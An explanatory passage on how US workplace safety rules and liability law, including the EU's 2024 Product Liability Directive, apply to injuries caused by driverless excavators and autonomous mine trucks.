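Where no specific rule exists, OSHA relies on the general duty clause, which requires employers to protect workers from recognized serious hazards. OSHA has applied it to workers at risk of being caught by an excavator's rotating body. The clause could cover a driverless excavator too, but it works best for dangers the industry already knows about. Before the incident in Western Australia, few people would have recognized the danger of a stopped truck that starts again as someone boards it. Publishing near misses, as Western Australia does, could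 make such dangers harder for employers to overlook.

MSHA's *Final Rule* requires US mines to have written safety programmes for mobile equipment on the surface, with input from miners. California was much stricter with farms. It required an operator at the controls of self-propelled machinery, according to *Cal-OSHA Regulatory Landscape* (Deffebach, 2020). Such a rule prevents accidents caused by an empty cab, but it also keeps the operator exposed to rollovers and vibration.

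### Who is liable when nobody is in the cab

Much of existing liability law still applies when a heavy machine has no operator. When an operator carelessly injures a passer-by, the operator's employer usually has to pay. A contractor that uses a driverless excavator still has to run a safe site, so an injured passer-by could sue the contractor for negligence, or the manufacturer or software developer if a defect caused the injury. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product.

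In the United States, workers' compensation generally pays injured employees without proof that the employer was at fault, but in return they usually cannot sue the employer. A pipe layer hit by a driverless excavator might still have a claim against the company that made the excavator's software.

Establishing what went wrong is hard. In the water cart collision, the controller chose the route, the mine had not marked the junction, and the truck could not stop in time. A court might divide the blame among several companies, and much of the evidence would be in software logs that the injured person does not control. The EU regulation may help a little, because it requires the instructions for a driverless machine to specify its intended working areas and danger zones. If a contractor used an excavator outside its intended working areas, it would be harder to blame the manufacturer alone.

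Contracts between the contractor and the developer can settle which of them ultimately pays, but an injured passer-by should not have to wait for the companies to resolve that. A city or public client could require insurance that pays victims first and leaves the companies to dispute liability afterwards. It could also require the companies to preserve the logs.
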